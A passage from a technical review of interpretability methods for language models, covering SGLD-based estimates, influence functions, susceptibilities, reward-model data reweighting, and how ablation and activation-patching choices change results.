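This is a serious problem for SGLD estimates in Pythia-1B, but the small transformer may not have it. Wang and colleagues supported several of their conclusions about heads with ablations, and they claim only that the order of the estimates is right, not their exact values. Lau and colleagues' accurate results come from networks whose geometry theorists can solve, so they don't establish how far a chain can safely move in a billion-parameter language model. Anyone using SGLD on such a model should measure the displacement and the KL divergence of the draws before interpreting the estimate.

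Strengthening the localization can keep the chains near the trained weights, but at the strengths required the loss gradient is negligible, so the draws are just random displacements around those weights. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the weights within about 0.05 times their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. With a γ of 1,000,000 and a smaller step size, all 48 chains stayed in the region.

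### When redrawing changes almost nothing

If we raise γ from 1 to 1,000,000 in the one-weight example, drawing by L gives a variance of 1/1,005,000 and drawing by A gives 1/1,000,100. The two variances differ by less than 0.5%.

| γ = 1,000,000 | Score L | Score A |
|---|---|---|
| **Draw by L** | 0.002488 | 0.0000498 |
| **Draw by A** | 0.002500 | 0.0000500 |

Changing the readout still changes the result fiftyfold, but redrawing the samples with the other loss hardly changes it. Neither loss had much influence on the draws, which came almost entirely from the *prior*, the distribution that the γ term alone would produce. The small effect of redrawing is therefore not evidence that the result is robust to the choice of sampling loss.

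She can detect this by doubling nβ in both the sampler and the estimate. If the prior dominates, the draws stay the same and the estimate doubles. If the loss dominates, the draws move closer to the trained weights and the estimate barely changes. In the example, doubling nβ raises L's estimate from 0.00249 to 0.00495 when γ is 1,000,000, but leaves it at 0.500 when γ is 1.

Ji and colleagues' accept-or-reject sampler, run at a radius of 0.1, fails this test. Doubling the inverse temperature multiplied the median estimate by 1.95 on artificial strings and by 1.99 on natural text. These estimates are therefore nearly proportional to total curvature and don't count constrained directions. They rank the components almost exactly as a direct calculation of the curvature does, with a correlation of at least 0.997.

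When the prior dominates, its shape matters a great deal. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement with the same loss and scored positions, but with a prior that moves every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix. The correlation between the component rankings under the two priors was 0.72 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

The doubling test also helps interpret the run with the misleading caption, which replaced the full KL divergence with the KL divergence among closing brackets in both the posterior and the estimate. Under the full KL divergence, doubling the inverse temperature lowered the draws' average KL divergence by only about 2.5% on artificial strings and 0.5% on natural text, so the original draws were already close to the prior. The new loss was mostly smaller, so it could move the draws away from the prior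 even less. Most of the drop to 0.683 on artificial strings therefore almost certainly came from the readout. The same is likely for the drop to 0.0006 on natural text, though a value that small could be sensitive to slight differences between the draws. Ji and colleagues also recorded the KL divergence among closing brackets for the original draws, so averaging those values would settle the question.

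The loss has more influence when nβ is large relative to γ. Ji and colleagues expressed the weights in units of their typical size and used the model's curvatures to calculate the quadratic part of the estimate at many values of nβ/γ. If the prior still dominated, the estimate would grow in proportion to this ratio. For the median component at the end of training, the estimate was 58% of the proportional value at a ratio of 1,000, 28% at 10,000 and 4% at 1,000,000.

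Even so, the estimate never levelled off as the ratio of nβ to γ rose. The curvatures range from large to tiny without a gap, so more directions count as constrained whenever the ratio rises. An estimate for such a component means little unless the researcher also reports nβ and γ.

### Reweighting saved draws

A researcher can sometimes use draws from one posterior to calculate averages under another, a method called *importance reweighting*. She weights each draw by its probability density under the new posterior divided by its density under the old one, then takes the weighted average of the scores. This changes the perturbation without requiring new draws.

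In the one-weight example with γ at 1, we can treat A's draws as L's if we weight each one by exp(−2450w²). Draws far from zero, which L would rarely produce, then contribute almost nothing.

The *effective sample size* shows how much information is left. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of draws, and if a single draw has all the weight, it is 1. For normal distributions with variances 1/a before reweighting and 1/b after it, the expected fraction is

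√(a(2b − a))/b.

With a = 101 and b = 5001, this is 0.20, so 1,000 draws by A are equivalent to about 200 draws by L, which is wasteful but usable.

The reverse, reweighting draws by L to match draws by A, doesn't work. Each draw would need a weight of exp(+2450w²), and these weights have infinite variance because 2b − a is negative. A typical draw by A lies about seven of L's standard deviations from zero, and L produces a value that extreme only about once in 500 billion draws. With a thousand draws by L, the reweighted score for A would usually come out near 0.04, while the correct value is 0.495.

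The effective sample size doesn't reliably reveal this error, since it is computed from the same draws that miss the important values. Here it would often be in the dozens, which might seem acceptable. The *Pareto diagnostic* instead fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate a shape parameter, k, which describes how quickly they thin out. A value above 0.5 means that the variance is infinite. The true k is 0.98 when we reweight from L to A. The problem doesn't arise when we reweight from A to L, because no weight can exceed 1.

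Ji and colleagues used both checks when they reweighted their random displacements into localized posteriors at 16 inverse temperatures. They required an effective sample size of at least 100 out of 128 forward-and-backward pairs and a k below 0.5, for both the actual KL divergence and its parabola. The combinations of component, checkpoint, radius and temperature met these requirements 55% of the time.

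The test is harder to pass with more model weights. If ten independent weights each behaved like the one in the example, reweighting from A to L would keep 0.2¹⁰ of the sample, or about one draw in ten million. Components of Pythia-1B have between 2 million and 34 million weights. Reweighting still works there because, with so many random changes, all displacements of a given radius do roughly the same damage, so the draws have nearly equal importance weights.

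If the KL divergences of the draws are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective fraction at inverse temperature τ is exp(−τ²s²). This falls to Ji and colleagues' threshold when τs is about 0.5. At smaller values of τs, the posterior is still close to the prior, so reweighting was reliable mainly where it changed little. In the settings that met the threshold, the quadratic part of the estimate was within 0.4% of strict proportionality to τ (a median, for radii up to 0.1).

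Ji and colleagues had to draw new samples to reach higher inverse temperatures. For seven components at six checkpoints, they ran a gradient-based sampler with an accept-or-reject step, once for the actual KL divergence and once for its parabola. Both runs passed the convergence check on the sampled loss in 405 of 630 cases, and most failures came at inverse temperatures of 100,000 or more, or from MLPs at the largest radius. They also sampled directly from the normal distribution that the parabola implies, which involves no chain and so has no convergence problem. When nβ/γ was 10,000, the median correction for the departure from the parabola was 0.03% of the estimate, and every sample stayed in the region of preserved predictions.

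## Changing the query or the training data in influence studies

So far, all the draws have come from models trained on one fixed dataset. Influence studies estimate how a readout would respond if that dataset changed. Choosing a different query changes only the readout, while upweighting a different training example changes the perturbation. Researchers usually compute the influence score in both cases without retraining the model, so the two changes can look alike in code.

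### The classical influence formula

Suppose training has found weights w* that minimise the total loss on the training set. Kreer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by an importance weight, initially 1, and define the influence of example i on a readout O as the rate at which O changes as the importance weight of example i increases.

At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Raising the importance of example i by a small amount ε adds ε∇ℓᵢ to the gradient, where ℓᵢ is the example's loss, so the model's weights must move until the gradient is zero again. Moving them by δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the total loss's second derivatives. The new minimum is therefore at δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Multiplying by the gradient of the readout and dividing by ε gives

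influence of i on O = −∇O(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*).

H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ describes how the weights move, so it belongs to the perturbation. Only ∇O comes from the readout, so a new query changes only that factor. A new training example replaces ∇ℓᵢ. A different training set generally changes w* and H too, and therefore every factor in the formula.

Although H is part of the perturbation, code often multiplies H⁻¹ by ∇O first, because this takes less compute when there are few queries and millions of training examples.

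The Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse, because the loss is flat in some directions. Damping, a common remedy, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Kreer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding a pull towards the trained weights, like the γ term in the localized posterior. Changing the damping therefore changes the perturbation.

### From a data shift to a covariance

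The posterior version replaces the readout at w* with its average over the localized posterior. Baker and colleagues shift the data by mixing in a fraction h of a new distribution. If L is the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new data, the mixture's loss is L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) times the prior.

The average of O is N/Z, where N is the integral of O times the unnormalised density and Z is the integral of that density. We write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the unshifted posterior and differentiate N/Z at h = 0 in three steps.

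1. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL, so N′/Z = −nβ⟨O ΔL⟩.
2. In the same way, Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.
3. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z).

Substituting gives

rate of change of ⟨O⟩ = −nβ(⟨O ΔL⟩ − ⟨O⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ Cov(O, ΔL).

The shift takes probability away from draws that fit the new data worse than average. If the readout tends to be high in those draws, the readout's average falls. The right-hand side uses only draws from the original posterior, so a researcher can estimate the response to a data shift without sampling from the shifted posterior.

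The derivation assumes that O doesn't depend on h. If the readout shifts with the data, the derivative gains a second term, ⟨dO/dh⟩, which is the effect of the readout change alone. Suppose that in the one-weight model from earlier, with losses of w²/2 on class A and 99w²/2 on class B, we shift the data from L, the mean of the two, towards A and use the mixture's loss both to draw values of w and to score them. The readout term is −0.490 and the perturbation term is +0.490, so they nearly cancel and the reported number falls at a rate of only 0.0001.

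If the posterior density is proportional to the prior times exp(−total loss), the identity for a single training example i gives the Bayesian influence mentioned earlier, −Cov(ℓᵢ, O). Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of this covariance is the classical formula when the Hessian is invertible.

The covariance can also detect effects that the classical formula misses. In the one-weight model, both classes have their lowest loss at w = 0, so every gradient there is zero and so is every classical influence. But giving class B more weight narrows the posterior around zero, so raising B's weight by 1% lowers the average loss on A by about 1%.

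### The same number in both directions

If the readout O is the loss on another example j, the Bayesian influence is −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), which is symmetric in i and j. It estimates both how upweighting i would change the loss on j and how upweighting j would change the loss on i. You can't tell from this value alone which example the researcher perturbed and which she scored. The classical formula is also symmetric when O is a loss, because the Hessian is symmetric.

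In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) define the kernel as the table of covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs. They treat a high covariance as evidence that the model processes the two inputs in similar ways. They contrast this with data attribution, which aims to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour.

Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a small transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each task. In theory, if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, their losses should have zero covariance. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. However, they did not know whether the network used separate weights for the two tasks.

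Influence can be equal in both directions but differ in importance. In the one-weight model, increasing either A's or B's weight by 1% lowers the average loss on the other by the same amount, about 0.000001. This is about 1% of A's average loss but only 0.01% of B's.

The symmetry also holds only for small changes around one fixed posterior. Extrapolating from those, we would expect removing either class to raise the average loss on the other by about 0.0001. Removing A does raise the loss on B by 0.0001, but removing B raises the loss on A by 0.0097, almost a hundred times as much, because B had kept w close to zero.

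Two common adjustments break the symmetry even for small changes. The first raises the weight of example i and lowers the weight of all other data to keep the total fixed. The influence on example j is then −Cov(ℓⱼ, ℓᵢ − L), and swapping i and j generally changes it. The second divides each score by the size of the training example's gradient but not the query's.

### Susceptibilities and their two sets of draws

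The susceptibility that Baker and colleagues use is the rate of change of ⟨O⟩ divided by nβ, which equals −Cov(O, ΔL). For an attention head, O is the rise in the full loss when only that head's weights move. To score a single token, they replace ΔL with ℓ − L, where ℓ is the loss on that token in its context. After they subtract each head's average score, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable. They interpret this as a sign that the head helps predict the token.

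The covariance involves three averages, and Baker and colleagues don't compute them all from the same draws. They use draws in which only the head's weights move for ⟨O ΔL⟩ and ⟨O⟩, but draws in which all weights move for ⟨ΔL⟩:

estimate = −⟨O ΔL⟩(head) + ⟨O⟩(head) × ⟨ΔL⟩(all).

This isn't the covariance over either set of draws. It can be rewritten as

−Cov(O, ΔL)(head) + ⟨O⟩(head) × [⟨ΔL⟩(all) − ⟨ΔL⟩(head)].

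The first term is the ordinary covariance over the head's own draws. The second depends on how differently the two perturbations affect the loss shift, so altering only the all-weight sampler could change the estimate.

The mixture may affect the conclusions drawn from the scores. For a given token, ⟨ΔL⟩(all) is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern across tokens to every head's scores, scaled by that head's ⟨O⟩. Baker and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation, on the scores from a three-million-weight transformer. The top pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. They attribute this pattern to the model having learned to divide text into words. That may be right, but the shared term could also be producing some of the uniformity.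 Recomputing the scores from each head's own draws would test this.

The second pattern is harder to explain this way because it separates all the heads in the circuit that continues repeated sequences from the remaining heads. Baker and colleagues found the same split in all four training runs they examined.

They scored about 160,000 tokens, using the same draws for every token within each head's run. Each token represents a different shift in the data, so scoring a new token formally changes the perturbation being studied. But the computation only re-scores existing draws, which the covariance identity allows because the shifts are infinitesimal. The scores therefore estimate how the posterior would begin to respond and don't establish what a large change in the data would do.

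Moving to another head does require new draws, and the cost reflects this. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost as

heads × draws × (one training step + one forward pass per dataset).

Adding a dataset requires only more forward passes, while each additional head requires a new sampling run. Scoring all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one point in training cost about $5,000.

### A control in which the draws ignore the loss

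Sampling from a posterior would be unnecessary if random noise around the trained weights gave the same susceptibilities. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They first computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and clustered tokens with similar susceptibilities. They then set nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampler and leaves only Gaussian noise, and repeated the analysis on the same tokens. The formula and the scored tokens stayed the same, so only the perturbation changed.

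| | Draws use the loss | Draws ignore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the top component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The loss clearly affects the result here, whereas redrawing the earlier, strongly localized example with a different loss changed almost nothing. With noise alone, the scores of different parts of the model were more alike, so a single component explains more of the variance.

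The drop in clusters is harder to interpret. Gordon and colleagues note that cluster quality has no clear measure, and they found only 249 clusters in Pythia-1.4B when its draws used the loss. That is fewer than the 288 found from noise in a model a hundredth of the size, so a lower count alone doesn't show that a method finds less structure.

The individual clusters are better evidence. Opening and closing double quotation marks are the same character, yet they fall into separate groups with draws that use the loss, but not with noise draws. The noise draws still produce a cluster for the start of closing HTML tags, but none for the start of opening tags.

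However, setting nβ to zero makes two changes at once. The draws no longer avoid directions that damage the model, and they can also spread further from the trained weights because the loss no longer constrains them. Comparing the posterior draws with noise scaled to raise the average loss by the same amount would show whether the directions matter or only the overall amount of damage.

### Choosing a query that has a gradient

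The classical formula needs the readout's gradient, so it can't be used for some obvious queries. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences help a language model learn a grammatical construction that those sentences don't contain. Each test item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

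Accuracy on these pairs can't serve as the query. A tiny change in the weights usually flips no answers, so the gradient is zero, and at the point where an answer does flip, the gradient doesn't exist. Dai and colleagues instead take the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and use the loss

−log(1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)).

The gradient of this loss gives a pair with margin m a weight of 1/(1 + eᵐ). The weight is about 0.05 for a margin of 3, 0.5 for a tie, and about 0.95 for a margin of −3. The query therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. Using the margin itself as the query would leave the model unchanged but count every pair equally, so different training sentences might come out as influential.

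The posterior version needs only the readout's value at each draw, not its gradient, so accuracy can be the query. Accuracy will be uninformative, though, if the draws stay so close to the trained weights that they rarely change an answer.

Dai and colleagues also divide each score by the size of the training sentence's gradient, adjusted for the estimated curvature. This stops sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. The division rescales the perturbation without changing the query, so in effect it compares sentences by the direction in which they push the weights.

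### A mask in the query and a mask in the training loss

Suppose a researcher studying worked solutions to maths problems cares only about the final answers, so she masks every other token. If she applies the mask to the query, she drops those tokens from the loss on which she is estimating the training data's influence. The influence score is a sum over tokens, like the loss, so the mask only removes some of its terms. The trained weights, the Hessian and any posterior draws stay the same.

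Applying the mask to the training loss instead changes the trained weights, and therefore the Hessian and the posterior. Scores from the original model can estimate the effect of giving the other tokens slightly less weight in training, but removing them from the loss entirely is a large change. The estimates also depend on which other tokens remain, so their sum may be misleading.

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) mask tokens in the data they use to fine-tune language models. They delete some of the prompt tokens and count the loss on only some of the response tokens, though the model still reads the whole response. They choose which tokens to keep using the gradient of the loss on separate validation data and a term that discourages the model from drifting away from its original weights. The validation loss serves as the query, and the mask is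 part of the perturbation.

Whether a response token is worth learning from depends on what remains in the prompt. If the prompt gives x = 3 and the response includes x² = 9, deleting x = 3 removes the information that explains that result. Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of response tokens changed more as they deleted more of the prompt, and that the ranking of prompt tokens also changed as they masked more of the response.

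They then compared two ways of choosing the tokens. The first scored each side as if the other were complete, while the second repeatedly updated each side's scores to account for the tokens remaining on the other. After fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, the second method scored 0.34 percentage points higher on the MATH benchmark when both sides kept 90% of their tokens, 0.92 points higher at 75%, and 1.66 points higher at 50%. Scores computed on complete examples became less reliable as more tokens were removed, but the gaps are small. The prompts and masks also changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

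Masking validation tokens would change the gradient used to score the training tokens. If the researcher kept the selected training tokens fixed, the fine-tuned model would be the same. If she used the new gradient to select tokens again, the change to the query would also change the training data.

### Turning a readout into training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use readouts to change the training data of a reward model, a network that scores responses to a prompt and that developers use to train language models. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better, and they often favour long or heavily formatted responses regardless of quality.

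The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by presenting the same responses in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct response is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard comparisons. A model that relies on style does well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and used SGLD to sample weights near the trained ones. Across these samples, they computed the covariance between the loss on each benchmark split and the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs. Up to this point, the benchmark was only a measurement, so adding another split would not have changed the sampled weights.

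They then specified how the benchmark losses should change. One target was for three observables, the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, to change in the proportions +2, −1 and −2. They inverted the table of covariances to find the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that should, to first order, change the losses in these proportions. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs, swapping the better and worse responses in any pair with a negative weight. The benchmark losses now determined what the new model learned, so the choice of observables had become part of the perturbation.

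A second target split each of the three losses by subject, such as chat, code and maths, to give fifteen observables. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs, with the change from the original model in brackets. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark whose losses were not used to compute the weights.

| Training data | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
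| Original weights | 87.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-observable target | 73.6 (−14.0) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0 (−5.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

The three-observable target raised the Hard score by about as much as it lowered the Easy score. We would expect this if the model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. The fifteen-observable target raised the Hard score by less but improved the overall score.

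RM-Bench is biased toward both targets because they were built from its losses. The three-observable target did better on RewardBench 2, which is more independent. But RewardBench 2 wasn't fully held out, since Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets and the reweighting strength. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of observables, because the fifteen-observable target specified zero change on Normal and used a stronger reweighting.

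The three-observable target had a serious side effect on safety prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy on Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% and accuracy on Hard rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The new model had started to favour the plainer response on these prompts, rather than just ignoring style.

Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was much longer. In 2,112 pairs, only the worse response was a refusal and the better one had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter had negative weights. The reweighting therefore weakened, and for some pairs reversed, the training signal that a full answer can be better than a refusal.

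To test this explanation, they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and trained again. The fall on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points, so these pairs account for roughly 70% of the damage there. The fall on Normal shrank from 16.8 to 4.5 points. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points instead of 14.2, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4. The readouts were the same before and after, so the recovery came from the change in training weights. The ablation doesn't show that refusals were the only reason these pairs had low weights, because Wang and colleagues estimate that length explains about 60% of the difference from the average weight.

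The covariances were useful for choosing a direction, but they couldn't predict the size of the effect. At the strength Wang and colleagues used, the first-order calculation predicts that the three-observable target would lower the loss on Hard by about 2, even though a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighting was far too strong for the linear approximation, and they treat the direction's success as an experimental finding.

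### Whether influence scores predict retraining

Some critics object that influence scores don't necessarily predict what happens when someone retrains the model without the data. The classical derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. If the loss is strictly convex, the formula approximates retraining without one example. But a neural network's loss can have many minima, and removing data may send training to a different one.

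Dai and colleagues reply that, for neural networks, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae and colleagues described in 2022. Roughly, this function gives the best model near the trained one after the weight of one example is changed, with penalties for changing the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data. An influence score can accurately estimate this response even if retraining from scratch gives a different result.

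This reply gives the scores a clear meaning by changing the perturbation. The query stays the same, but the altered model is a nearby adjustment of the current model instead of a newly trained network. That adjustment may be enough for someone who wants to know what the current model is sensitive to, but someone deciding which data to delete needs evidence about the newly trained network.

The posterior version has a similar gap, because it describes an average over weights near one trained model, while retraining produces a new model. *Patterning*, an earlier paper on the method behind the reward-model experiment, assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian posterior favours, which it calls a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. In one of its experiments, small transformers could classify bracket sequences with either of two algorithms that fitted the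 training data perfectly. Reweighting the data according to susceptibilities changed the proportion of retrained models that used each algorithm.

Retraining tests suggest that influence scores can pick out useful groups of examples. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't directly illustrate it, about 2.5% of the training text. They retrained with the same starting weights and data order, and compared the result with that of removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

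The researchers computed the scores from one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the selected training sentences weren't just helping the model with the pairs in the query. They also tested each retrained model on all 15 phenomena, which changes only the readout. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3 points. The selected sentences therefore mattered for particular phenomena and weren't just useful in general.

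In a broader test, Kreer and colleagues retrained on many random subsets of the data and checked how well the scores predicted the query losses. For a small image classifier, Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the inverse Hessian in the classical formula. Bayesian influence did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

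The reward-model weights also worked better in some models than in others. Wang and colleagues computed them on Gemma 2 9B and reused them to train other reward models, without computing new covariances. The three-observable weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. A change to the data that passes a retraining test in one model may therefore have much less effect in another.

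## Changing the metric or the replacement value in ablation and patching

Varying an ablation or patching experiment takes much less compute than varying a retraining test, because an altered run uses about as much compute as an ordinary one. Researchers can therefore easily try many variations, and they haven't settled on a standard procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven studies of circuits and found that no two used the same combination of settings. Most of these settings are part of the perturbation.

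| Choice | Examples | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Component | attention head, MLP, connection between two components | perturbation |
| Replacement value | zero, average, value from another input, noise, optimised constant | perturbation |
| Token position | every position, only the last | perturbation |
| Direction | break a working run, repair a broken one | perturbation |
| Metric | logit difference, probability, KL divergence, accuracy | readout |
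| Summary over prompts | average of percentages, percentage of averages | readout |

### Components, directions and corrupted prompts

Replacing a head's whole output changes what every later component receives, while replacing a single connection, or *edge*, changes only what one later component receives from that head. Researchers can also remove only the part of an activation that encodes one concept, a method closely related to probing.

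Patching can either break a working run or repair a broken one. *Noising* inserts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, while *denoising* inserts clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can identify different components. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B both work. Breaking either one spoils the answer, so noising finds both. Repairing just one doesn't restore the answer because the other is still broken, so denoising finds neither. If either component is enough for a correct answer, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. The metric is the same throughout, so the disagreement comes entirely from the perturbation.

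The corrupted prompt is also part of the perturbation, even in denoising, where it is the model's input. Replacing one token with another has the same effect as overwriting its *embedding*, the list of numbers the model first converts the token into, so we can describe the corrupted run as a run on the clean prompt with altered activations.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what an experiment can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that track which leader the prompt names. It misses components that represent only that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts.

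### What replaces the output

Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers may not treat it as "no information". Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts its output on another prompt, chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation also uses another prompt, but one that matches the original except for the information under study, such as the names.

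Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of this number. The square is always 1, so the component carries no information about the prompt that later layers use. Mean ablation still changes the result on every prompt, because it inserts 0, whose square is 0. All of that damage is spoofing, and resample ablation would avoid it because it inserts either +1 or −1, whose square is still 1.

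To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

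They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts in which the model must predict whether John or Mary receives something. For the median head or MLP, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The constant carries no information about the prompt either, so most of the damage from the usual methods can't be due to lost information. Even the best constant may still disrupt later layers somewhat, so the damage it does may not come only from losing the component's information.

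In optimal ablation, the readout affects the perturbation, because the constant is chosen to minimize the loss. Suppose a component's output goes straight to the model's output, and is 0 on nine prompts in ten and 10 on the tenth. The best constant is 1 if the loss is squared error and 0 if it is absolute error. A researcher who changes the loss and refits the constant has changed both the readout and the perturbation. To change only the readout, she has to keep the old constant and rescore the same ablated runs with the new loss.

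### Noise or new tokens, probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied both the perturbation and the measurement. They first tried to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject of each prompt, either by adding strong random noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the subject of the other prompt in the pair. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much the correct answer recovered.

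An earlier study by Meng and colleagues used noise and located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak was barely visible, whichever metric they used. For every number of layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens.

They also compared token positions. The table shows the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

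| | Score logit difference | Score probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Swap the tokens** | 1.22 | 4.33 |
| **Add noise** | 0.77 | 1.74 |

Moving across a row changes only the metric, and moving down a column changes only the perturbation. Switching from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio by about 3.5 with swapped tokens but only 2.3 with noise, so the effect of the metric depends on the perturbation. With noise and logit difference, the last token is less important than the middle ones. Part of the reason may be that a given rise in logit difference hardly changes a probability near zero but greatly changes one near one half, so probability exaggerates the difference between positions with large and small effects.

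Measuring probability can also miss a component. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2 small for the John-and-Mary task, including two heads that work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability detected only one.

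The corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was −0.027 or lower. The missed head's effect was −0.022. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the original answer's probability to 0.0005. Measuring probability then detected neither head, but measuring logit difference in the same patched runs still detected both.

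Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference over probability and, on more tentative evidence, swapping tokens over adding noise. They suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. On clean prompts, the heads that copy out the answer put 58% of their attention on the correct name, but after noise was added they put 26% on it and 21% on the other name. Restoring the heads that normally steer these copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap, but only about half of it after noise. On some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did.

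### Testing a published circuit again

Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts containing three unrelated names. They did the same to heads inside the circuit, except at the token positions where the circuit used them. The ablated model kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small variations.

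| Variation | Effect on the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher | perturbation |
| Insert outputs from single prompts instead of averages | lower | perturbation |
| Ignore token positions when ablating | lower | perturbation |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher | perturbation |
| Average each prompt's percentage | much higher | readout |

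Changing the number of prompts behind an average changes the value that the experiment inserts. The last row, by contrast, leaves the altered runs unchanged and affects only whether the percentage is computed from totals or averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 4 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 2 on both. The ablated total is 80% of the full total, but the percentages for the two prompts are 200% and 50%, which average 125%. Percentages like these also become unstable when the full model's logit difference is small.

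A higher score isn't necessarily better. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the closest match to what Kevin Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit alone preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did, so something outside the circuit must normally weaken that preference.

Ablating edges raises the score in some experiments and lowers it in others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping only the selected edges gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points lower than keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components. That work used a different task, different models and a metric that can't exceed 100%, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the reversal.

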